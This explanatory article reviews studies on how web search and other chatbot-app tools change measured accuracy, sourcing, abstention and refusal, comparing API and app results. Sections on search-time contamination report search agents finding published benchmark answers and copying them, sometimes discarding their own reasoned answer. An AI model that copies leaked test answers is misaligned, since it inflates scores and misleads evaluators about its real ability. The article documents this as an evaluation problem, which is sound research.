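# How built-in web search and other tools change the measured accuracy, sourcing and refusals of chatbots

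## What a chatbot app adds to the model behind it

A chatbot app is a website or phone app where a person types a question and gets a written answer. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In each app, the answers are written by a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The app adds other software to the model, some of which changes what the answer contains. This software can search the web, run calculations, open files, and place hidden instructions before the user's question.

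All three companies also sell programmers access to their models without the app, through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model and get text back. A plain API request includes none of the app's tools or hidden instructions, so developers who want them have to add them.

Most people use the apps, but most researchers test the API, because a program can send it thousands of questions. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about studies of health advice, where copying answers out of the app by hand is slow and the models change every few months. The app and the API may give different answers, so a test result describes only the one that was tested. Web search is the obvious feature to check for such differences, because it gives the model information that was not in its training data.

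### The layers of an app

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divide the path between question and answer into nine layers, from the text box to the formatting of the reply. The layers that might affect accuracy, sourcing or refusals are the system prompt, the choice of model, the tools, the filters and the memory, while the others hardly matter for these outcomes.

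A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. In an app, the company writes it and normally keeps it hidden. Wang and colleagues used some of the copies that circulate publicly, but warn that these may be incomplete or out of date. In the API, the developer writes the system prompt or leaves it empty.

The app also affects which model answers. A user can pick a name such as "GPT 5.3 Instant" from a menu, but companies generally don't reveal which exact version handles a given message. The version may depend on the user's subscription or on an experiment the company is running on some accounts. ChatGPT also has a health mode, with its own specific training, that turns on automatically when the app detects a personal health question. Pu and colleagues selected this mode by hand for 50 questions, but it activated for only 42, because the other eight were about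 somebody else's health. Apps also fix settings that an API developer can change, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

Filters are harder to study because outsiders see only the final text. An app could block a request before the model receives it, or replace a draft answer with a standard message. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from the software around it.

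An app's memory, meaning the facts it has saved from earlier conversations, can affect its searches as well as the wording of its answers. OpenAI's help article *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, last updated around 20 October 2026, gives the example of a user who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco. If that user asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. Two people can therefore type the same words and trigger different searches. Testers usually turn memory off and start a new conversation for every question, which makes results easier to repeat but excludes a feature that many users have.

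### One web search, step by step

A tool is a function that the model can call while it is answering. The model only produces text, so it can't open a web page itself. Its input includes a notice that a search tool is available, and the model can write a short request in an agreed format instead of an ordinary sentence. Software outside the model recognises the request, runs the search and adds the results to the context window, which is the text the model can use as it writes. The model then continues its answer.

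As of 28 November 2026, Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool* has a worked example in which Claude looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon.

1. The model decides whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or mathematics. The line is not sharp: a birth date from 1916 is surely an established fact, and in the example Claude searches for it anyway.
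2. The model writes a query, here "claude shannon birth date".
3. The search software returns results. Each has an address, a title, the date when the site last changed, and some content. In the example there is one result, a Wikipedia article.
4. The model reads the results and may search again. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several things can take ten or more.
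5. The model writes the answer and attaches links to particular stretches of it.

Any step can go wrong. The model may not search when it should. Companies do not disclose how their apps decide whether to search, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

The search query can differ a lot from the user's question. OpenAI describes a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names a drug the researcher didn't mention. Microsoft says that in the simplest form of search on Azure, its cloud service, the model instead forwards the user's question directly to the search tool.

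Models also differ in whether they can open web pages. As of 26 November 2026, OpenAI described searching, opening a page and searching for text within a page as three separate actions in its API, and said only reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can do the last two. A model that can't open pages has to write from whatever the search returned.

In the Shannon example, Claude's answer gives a date and a birthplace, Petoskey in Michigan, and cites the Wikipedia article for both. The accompanying excerpt, which Anthropic limits to 150 characters, includes the date but ends without mentioning Petoskey. The article may well name the town further down, but a reader has to open it to find out. The citations can also leave out pages that influenced the answer. OpenAI lets developers retrieve a full list of the pages a model consulted, which is often longer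 than the list of pages it cited.

A tester who adds search to an API request also has to choose which version to use. In OpenAI's newer interface, the model decides whether to search, while the search model in the older one, Chat Completions, always searches before answering. Developers can also restrict searches to certain websites, use stored copies of pages instead of the live web, or change how much of the results the model receives. Two studies that both report results "with search" may therefore have tested rather different setups.

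### Code execution and file retrieval

Code execution works the same way. The model writes a short program, a separate computing environment runs it, and the output goes back into the context window. This is useful for arithmetic and data tables, where a model can make mistakes if it answers without running code.

Code execution has also become part of search. With recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write code that filters the results so that only the relevant parts reach the context window. Anthropic's announcement, *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, gives an average performance gain of 11% on two search benchmarks, with 24% less input for the model to process. The API supplies code execution automatically, so a developer who asks only for search can get some code execution too. A test that compares this kind of search with no search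 therefore measures the combined effect of search and code execution.

In file retrieval, software copies a document into the context window or, when there is too much text, copies only the passages that match the question. Apps can load web pages the same way. When a user gives Claude a link to a long article, the app loads the entire article, according to Anthropic's help page *Enable and use web search* (as of 29 October 2026). Gemini's sources for an answer can include files the user has uploaded and, if the user has connected Google Workspace, their documents and emails, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* (as of 23 October 2026).

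### Which tools are on by default

According to the current documentation, the apps can generally search the web without being asked, while the standard APIs can't until a developer adds the search tool to the request.

| Product | Web search by default | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app | On. May search automatically, on every plan and for people who are not signed in | OpenAI, about 20 October 2026 |
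| Claude app, new version | On. No switch; Claude searches "when it helps" | Anthropic, 29 October 2026 |
| Claude app, older version | Depends on a switch in the chat window | Anthropic, 29 October 2026 |
| Gemini app | On. Uses Google Search automatically | Google, undated |
| OpenAI API | Off until the developer adds it | OpenAI, 26 November 2026 |
| Claude API | Off until the developer adds it | Anthropic, 28 November 2026 |
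| Gemini API | Off until the developer adds it | Google, 17 October 2026 |

There are exceptions among both developer services and apps. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for developers running Claude on longer tasks, has search on by default. In the apps, an organisation's settings can override the default. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to enable search before anyone can use it. In some restricted ChatGPT workspaces, the app uses stored web results or can't search at all, according to an undated OpenAI help article.

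In the Gemini API, code execution is a separate tool that developers can combine with search. The apps can read a file only after the user uploads it or connects an account.

Defaults also change quickly. When Anthropic launched search in 2025 for paying users in the United States, they had to turn it on in their profile settings (*Claude can now search the web*). In May 2026, Anthropic's help page, then titled *Enabling and using web search*, still described only a version with a switch. By late October, the page also had a note about the new version, which has no switch. A study of "Claude with default settings" therefore needs to give a date so that readers can tell what it tested. Wang and colleagues, who collected their data between March and May 2026, found no way to turn off search in Gemini, so they put a written request not to search before each question.

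### What the studies measure

Suppose a tester asks *N* questions with known answers. The model gets *C* right and *W* wrong. It declines *A* because it doesn't know or can't establish the answer (abstentions), and *R* because the request counts as harmful, sensitive or against policy (refusals). Every question falls into one group, so *N* = *C* + *W* + *A* + *R*.

Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right, *C*/*N*. Accuracy among attempted answers, *C*/(*C* + *W*), leaves out the questions the model declined. Because a model's answer to the same question can vary between tries, careful studies repeat each question and average the results; Wang and colleagues used five runs.

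A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Researchers often count wrong answers instead, which is convenient but rough because a correct answer can include false details. They also divide the count in different ways. If a model gives *W* wrong answers and *C* correct answers to *N* questions, *W*/*N* is the share of all questions it got wrong. *W*/(*N* − *C*) is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, and some benchmarks publish this as a "hallucination rate".

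Abstentions and refusals can look alike from outside. "I couldn't find a reliable figure" is an abstention and "I can't discuss candidates" is a refusal, but "I can't help with that right now" could be either. Auditors, who test live products without access to their internal settings, often combine the two into a non-response rate, (*A* + *R*)/*N*. If this rate falls after a company adds search, the model may be finding more answers or refusing less, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

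Citation support is whether a cited page states what the chatbot attributes to it. It is usually measured as the share of checked citations that pass this test. It is independent of accuracy. A chatbot can faithfully repeat a false claim from an unreliable page, so that the citation is supported but the answer is wrong. It can also give a correct answer but link to a page that doesn't contain it.

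### Why one number is not enough

In this invented example, a tester asks a model the same 100 questions twice, first in a tool-free test, where the model has only its training and the prompt, and then with web search. The model refuses no questions in either test.

| Invented example | Without tools | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 20 | 28 |
| Abstained | 40 | 2 |
| Accuracy, *C*/*N* | 40% | 70% |
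| Accuracy among attempted answers, *C*/(*C* + *W*) | 67% | 71% |
| Wrong answers among all questions, *W*/*N* | 20% | 28% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, *W*/(*N* − *C*) | 33% | 93% |

The model's maker could truthfully announce that search raised accuracy by 30 percentage points, and a critic could as truthfully reply that the number of wrong answers went up by 40%, or that the "hallucination rate" nearly tripled. A reader who looked only at the row for accuracy among attempted answers would conclude that search made little difference, because that figure hardly changes.

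The model almost stopped abstaining. It attempted 98 questions instead of 60 and got about the same proportion of them right. The figure in the last row jumped mostly because its denominator, the number of questions without a correct answer, fell from 60 to 30. Nearly all of those 30 were answered wrongly, whereas many of the earlier 60 were answered "I don't know".

Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *p* points, the model scores 40 − 20*p* without tools and 70 − 28*p* with search. Search therefore scores higher as long as *p* is below 3.75, which seems a safe assumption for trivia but probably not for drug doses.

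The totals also don't show which answers changed. Search may have left all 60 original answers unchanged while the model attempted 38 more questions, getting 30 right and 8 wrong. But the totals would be the same if search had also corrected ten of the original mistakes and made ten correct answers wrong. A researcher has to compare the results question by question to tell which happened.

### How researchers make the comparison

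The most direct way to measure a tool's effect is to ask the same model the same questions with the tool on and off. If researchers repeat the questions enough times to rule out chance, the difference in results is the tool's effect. Studies have used this method to test web search, code execution and file reading, and to measure refusals of sensitive requests. They mostly use the API, where the tester controls the settings, so the app's other layers don't affect the results.

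Other researchers send identical prompts to the app and to the API. This comparison includes the system prompt, the filters and everything else the app adds, but these all change at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference. The tools may not differ, though. Wang and colleagues turned them off where they could, and Pu and colleagues turned search on in both the app and the API for one of their two models.

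Audits test the live product people use by comparing its answers with an outside standard, such as the text of a cited page, a claim that fact-checkers have debunked, or the official rules of an election. They rarely include a version without search, so auditors can report how often the answers are wrong but not how search changed that rate.

Studies of real use analyze conversations people had with the apps for their own reasons. Researchers can compare the questions that led to a search with those that didn't, and look at which sources users saw. Accuracy is much harder to judge in these conversations because nobody prepared the correct answers in advance.

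## Experiments that switch web search on and off

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the on/off experiment, with models that could not look anything up. They collected 600 questions, called FreshQA, and used 500 of them for testing. The questions fall into four equal groups: those whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year or less (such as Brad Pitt's most recent film), and those with a false premise. One question in the last group asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, a tournament he didn't play in.

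The team graded every response by hand in two ways. Relaxed grading required only the main answer to be right, while strict grading required every fact in the response to be right and up to date. Responses of "I don't know" received no credit under either method.

Without search, no model got more than 46.4% of the questions right under relaxed grading, or 32.0% under strict grading. OpenAI's GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the questions with fast-changing answers. Vu and colleagues then entered each question word for word into Google Search and pasted the results, with their dates, into the prompt. They also included a few worked examples of reasoning from search results. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 32.6 percentage points under relaxed grading and 49.0 points under strict grading.

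That is a very large gain, but both the search results and the worked examples were new. Some of the gain probably came from questions that GPT-4 had previously declined to answer. The model also never had to decide whether to search or what to search for, as chatbots today usually do.

Most later experiments give the model a search tool and leave those decisions to it. Each result holds for one model, one set of questions and one search engine, and usually for the API rather than an app.

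### Error rates in the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, gives error rates with browsing on and off.

The company used two public sets of questions that call for long answers. Answers to LongFact questions are detailed accounts of broad concepts or particular objects, such as people and places. Answers to FActScore questions are biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model, listed all the relevant factual claims in each answer. Other copies of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

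The figures below come from two charts in the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. They show the share of claims that contain errors for o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

| Question set | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
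|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing reduced errors everywhere, by far the most on biographies. This makes sense because biographies are full of dates, places and job titles that may appear only a few times in a model's training data, whereas thousands of texts explain a broad concept.

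Error rates also depended on the model. On the LongFact questions about objects, the older GPT-4o made errors in 1.1% of its claims with browsing off, while o3 made errors in 5.1% with browsing on. Comparing only these two results would make browsing appear to cause errors.

Even if only 1% of claims are wrong, an answer with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The grader, o3, also searched the same web as the models it was grading. If a model repeated a false claim from a web page, o3 might have found the same page and marked the claim true, which would make the models look more accurate with browsing on than they were.

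For short questions, the card gives results only with web search off. On SimpleQA, a set of fact-seeking questions with one short answer each, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, leaving about 5% unanswered. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% for the same model with web search. The two figures come from separate evaluations, so the 40-point gap is not a controlled result, though differences in set-up are unlikely to explain most of it. SimpleQA can hardly measure further progress with search on, because about 3% of its questions are faulty.

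OpenAI has not repeated this comparison in every later card. *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) measures factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts, partly taken from real ChatGPT conversations, but describes no test with browsing on and off. For models newer than GPT-5, the comparisons here come from outside researchers.

### Which questions search helps with

Web search can supply facts that postdate a model's training data, and it could also help with obscure facts. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but little known and others invented. The models often abstained on the invented items and gave wrong answers more often about the real ones. The researchers suspect that a real but obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to lead the model to guess, while an invented one leaves none. With search, the model could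 consult the paper instead of guessing.

Search adds little when a question mainly requires reasoning or well-known facts. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, with web access and with all websites blocked. Scores barely changed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but on SimpleQA, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research more than doubled its score when it could search.

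### What errors remain in longer conversations

HalluHard is a harder test because the model must write open-ended answers and cite a source for each factual claim. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Half the papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and all the papers and guidelines date from 2023 or earlier. The models' training data should already cover that period, so any benefit from search in those two areas comes from better access to details.

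An automated judge picks out claims from each answer and, where it can, fetches the full text of the cited source, including PDF files. It then checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, import or function call.

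The table shows these rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, with search at the API's default settings.

| Area | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
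| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate rose slightly for Opus 4.5 on programming and for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions, but both increases are small enough that they could be noise.

A true claim with the wrong source attached counts as a hallucination here, so these percentages don't mean that Opus 4.5 without search was wrong 60% of the time. Part of the improvement with search must come from easier sourcing, because copying a link from a results page is much easier than remembering a source.

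Fan and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. With search, the rate of bad references, where the source wasn't real, fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate of claims that the source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

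One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The OpenAI model cited research papers more often, while the Anthropic model relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to read in full. This probably explains some of the difference between them.

Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later in the conversation. On the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates tended to rise from one turn to the next.

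On a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human reviewers 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about content. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgments. The exact rates are therefore uncertain by at least a few points, but this casts little doubt on the fall from 84% to 30%.

### When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

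A search can return pages on the right topic that don't answer the question. Ideally, the model would then use what it already knows or abstain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Sufficient Context* by placing fixed passages in the prompt instead of running a live search, so they could examine exactly what text the model received.

The researchers call a text sufficient if someone could use it to give a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A sufficient text can still be wrong, since the definition doesn't require the answer to be true. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the texts, and its labels matched human ones on 93% of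 115 difficult examples.

Adding text made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without any text and on 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Fewer abstentions are welcome when the text supplies the answer, as it often did. But when the text was insufficient, the models answered many questions wrongly instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident. Better retrieval would not remove all the errors, because even with sufficient text, the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions.

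Making a model abstain whenever its text is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the larger models got between 35% and 62% of such questions right. Sometimes the answer came from training, and sometimes the text supplied one missing piece. Yes/no questions can also be guessed correctly. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small program to predict errors from the model's own confidence and the sufficiency of the text, and had it withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Across the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%.

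### When no answer exists

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested 1,188 questions, about half of which nobody can answer as asked. The unanswerable ones ask about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). The other half are answerable questions of similar length and subject.

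Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool that searched a copy of Wikipedia, up to ten times per question. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the models correctly withheld an answer 47.7% of the time on average with search, compared with 54.7% without it. Xie and colleagues describe these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes. The differences are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

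The second average also depends heavily on one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more with search. For most of these models, search greatly increased right answers while only slightly reducing abstentions.

The net result of those two effects depends on what people ask. If a share *u* of questions has no answer, the published averages imply that search changes the overall share of correct responses by 13.3(1 − *u*) − 7.0*u* percentage points. Search therefore helps overall if *u* is below about 0.66, and unanswerable questions are probably much rarer than that in ordinary use. However, this calculation gives a made-up answer the same weight as a missed one.

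How often models abstain seems to depend heavily on the kind of page a search returns. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that appeared to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents appeared to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated there was none.

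Only 13% to 22% of the documents were of the helpful kind. People write about what they know, so few pages explain that a question has no known answer, such as who will win a future World Cup. The comparison shows only a correlation, because questions that attract such pages may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When the researchers added ten artificial documents of this kind to the collection for each question, average abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points. They suspect that many of these documents ranked too low in the search results to reach the models.

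### How the set-up changes the result

Xie and colleagues raised the maximum number of search turns for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and peaked at around seven, but the model abstained less often on unanswerable questions as the limit rose. Searches beyond the accuracy peak therefore made abstention worse and added to the cost without improving accuracy.

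The researchers then gave six models different collections to search.

| Where the model searched | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 copy | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Live web | 72.3% | 46.5% |

Accuracy on the answerable questions is surprisingly similar across the four setups. A copy of Wikipedia that was seven years out of date did almost as well as a current one, which means few of these questions can have depended on recent events. An old copy would presumably have done much worse on FreshQA. The noisy text lowered accuracy only slightly, but the models searched much more, and each correct response cost about 3.6 times as much as with the current Wikipedia. The live web, which the apps use, gave the most correct answers and the fewest abstentions.

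Instructions also affect how often models abstain. When Xie and colleagues told the models that abstaining was a valid response, average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. A few examples of good abstentions raised the abstention rate to 63.4%. Both additions take a few lines in the system prompt, and both changed abstention more than search did on average. An API test without the app's system prompt may therefore give the wrong size, or even the wrong direction, for the effect of search.

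Whether search raises or lowers accuracy can also depend on the type of question. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) found that search lowered GPT-5.3's accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias.

### When the test's answers are online

Researchers usually publish their test questions and answers so that others can repeat the test. A model that can search the web may find the answers and copy them. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. To look for it, they checked the search records of the three Perplexity models for pages from a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

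On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the models found such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was around 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In some records, a model worked out its own answer and then replaced it with the one it had found.

To check whether the affected questions were just easier, Han and colleagues asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the copies raised the total HLE score by roughly half a point. Search itself had a much larger effect, about tripling Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE. Half a point could still affect a close ranking. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for example, were only 2.2 points apart on the same test.

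Hugging Face is only one website, however. The team also limited searches to pages published before each test's release. With this limit, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with the whole web, but still well above those without search. Some of the usual gain from search therefore seems to come from newer pages, which may include copies or discussions of the answers. This is only a rough guide, because the date filter depends on information that some pages lack.

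*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions, though some of those pages may simply have been good sources on the topic. The figure was 13.8% under a stricter definition, which also required a substantial part of the question's wording to appear. These figures don't measure how much web search would raise a model's score.

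Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured both for Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba model that searches and reads pages over many steps. They used six medical tests and had another model check whether any page the agent read contained the answer to a test question.

| Test | No search | Search | Questions whose answer the agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
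| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

The last column limits how much of each gain copying can explain. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points although the agent found the answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, so nearly all of that gain must have come from something else. On MedMCQA, copying could have contributed much more. However, the checker misses some cases. On Medbullets, it caught 83% of those that people had identified.

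Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. The 4% figure appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions and its 20.8% accuracy on the 77 for which no page related to the test came up. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the difference may come from weaker clues, or the 77 questions may have been harder.

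When the agent found an answer, it nearly always used it. On MedMCQA, its working answer was right 19% of the time just before it read a page containing the answer and 79% just after. The first figure is low partly because a step without a working answer counted as wrong. Some websites list the options in a different order from the test, so the agent sometimes copied the wrong letter at first and corrected itself a step or two later.

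Frequent leaks don't always raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but search raised its accuracy only from 97% to 99% because there was little room to improve. Searching a narrower set of sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. A research agent from the company Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles.

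## Experiments that send the same prompts to the app and the API

Most of the experiments that switched search on and off used the API, so they can't show whether search has the same effect in an app. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compared the app with the API on safety questions, general knowledge, health advice, conversations about delusions, and news. Only one of them also switched search on and off in both.

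### One model, both routes, with and without search

In that study, Encarnación and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default ChatGPT model for people who were not signed in. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from two public tests. Of these, 198 came from BBQ, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes. One BBQ question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Other BBQ questions include the missing information. The other 203 came from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. A typical SafetyBench question quotes a paragraph and asks whether its speaker shows bias.

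The team asked every question three times in each of four set-ups and collected all 4,812 responses within a week. In the table, "inconsistent" is the share of questions whose three answers were not all the same.

| Test and measure | API, no search | API, search | App, no search | App, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy | 81.9% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, accuracy | 88.5% | 80.6% | 85.9% | 84.4% |
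| BBQ, inconsistent | 13.1% | 19.2% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, inconsistent | 6.4% | 12.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% |

Accuracy was lower with search in all four comparisons. Unlike the FreshQA and biography tasks, where search brought large gains, these questions rarely need the web. For example, no web page can show which imaginary relative disliked the phone. A search can only add text on the general topic, perhaps an article about older people and smartphones, and this might push the model towards the stereotyped answer. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't trace individual mistakes back to search results.

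Without search, the app was less accurate than the API by 2.8 points on BBQ and 2.6 points on SafetyBench. The SafetyBench difference was statistically significant, and the BBQ difference was just short of significance.

The search and no-search conditions differed slightly between the app and the API. For the app's no-search condition, the researchers left ChatGPT in its default state, in which it may search on its own. Its responses contained no citations, so it probably seldom did. For the search condition, they selected web search in the app's tool menu, but in the API they only made the tool available. Selecting it may have pushed the app more strongly to search.

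Some disagreement between the app and the API is ordinary variation between tries. On SafetyBench without search, two API responses to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, two app responses 8.2% of the time, and an app response and an API response 10.3% of the time. Across both tests, disagreement between the app and the API was 14% to 30% higher than disagreement within the less consistent route. The route therefore has some effect of its own, but if a tester asked each question once through each route, most of the disagreement would be due to chance.

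The model declined to choose any option in six of 1,188 responses, four in the app and two in the API, all on BBQ questions with search off. Encarnación and colleagues call these abstentions, but they are closer to refusals, since a model that didn't know the answer could have picked "can't be determined". The six cases came from four questions, which all mentioned age, race or religion, and none of the four produced the same reaction on every try. Six cases are too few to show whether search or the choice between app and API affects refusals.

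### Why the effect of search has no single value

Suppose GPT-5.3 Instant scores 88.5% on SafetyBench through the API without tools and 84.4% in the app with search on. To find out how much of the 4.1-point gap comes from search and how much from the rest of the app, a researcher can either add search first and then switch to the app, or switch to the app first and then add search.

| Order | First change | Second change | Total |
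|---|---|---|---|
| Route, then search | API to app, both without search: −2.6 | Search added in the app: −1.5 | −4.1 |
| Search, then route | Search added in the API: −7.9 | API to app, both with search: +3.8 | −4.1 |

Both calculations are correct. In the first, moving to the app causes a larger loss than search does. In the second, search causes a large loss, and moving to the app recovers almost half of it.

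Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already happened. Search lowered the score by 7.9 points in the API and 1.5 in the app, so it has no single effect here. The interaction is the difference between the two, 6.4 points. Without an interaction, the total change would split the same way whichever change came first.

Averaging the two orders gives a loss of 4.7 points from search and a gain of 0.6 points from the app. These figures add up correctly, but they describe neither product. The 0.6-point gain also makes the app look slightly more accurate than the API, which was true only with search on.

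Search lowered the BBQ score by 4.1 points in the API and 3.2 in the app, a difference small enough to be chance. An API experiment would have predicted the loss in the app quite well on BBQ, but on SafetyBench it would have overestimated the loss about fivefold. Nothing about the two tests makes it obvious in advance which API result would carry over to the app.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. In 32 cases, the researchers couldn't tell which SafetyBench option a response gave, so they assigned one at random, as the test's rules require. If all 32 were in one set-up, its measured accuracy would probably be about three points too low, which is less than half the size of the interaction.

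### The gap that remains without tools

Wang and colleagues tested seven systems on nine sets of questions, turning tools off in ChatGPT and Claude. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so that a model update was unlikely to affect only one of them.

The API still scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it was statistically significant for all seven systems.

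The last column of the table shows the rank correlation between the seven systems' order in the API and their order in the apps. A correlation of 1 means the orders were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Test | What it measures | API | App | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
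| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a text | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | Working out which of two things a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
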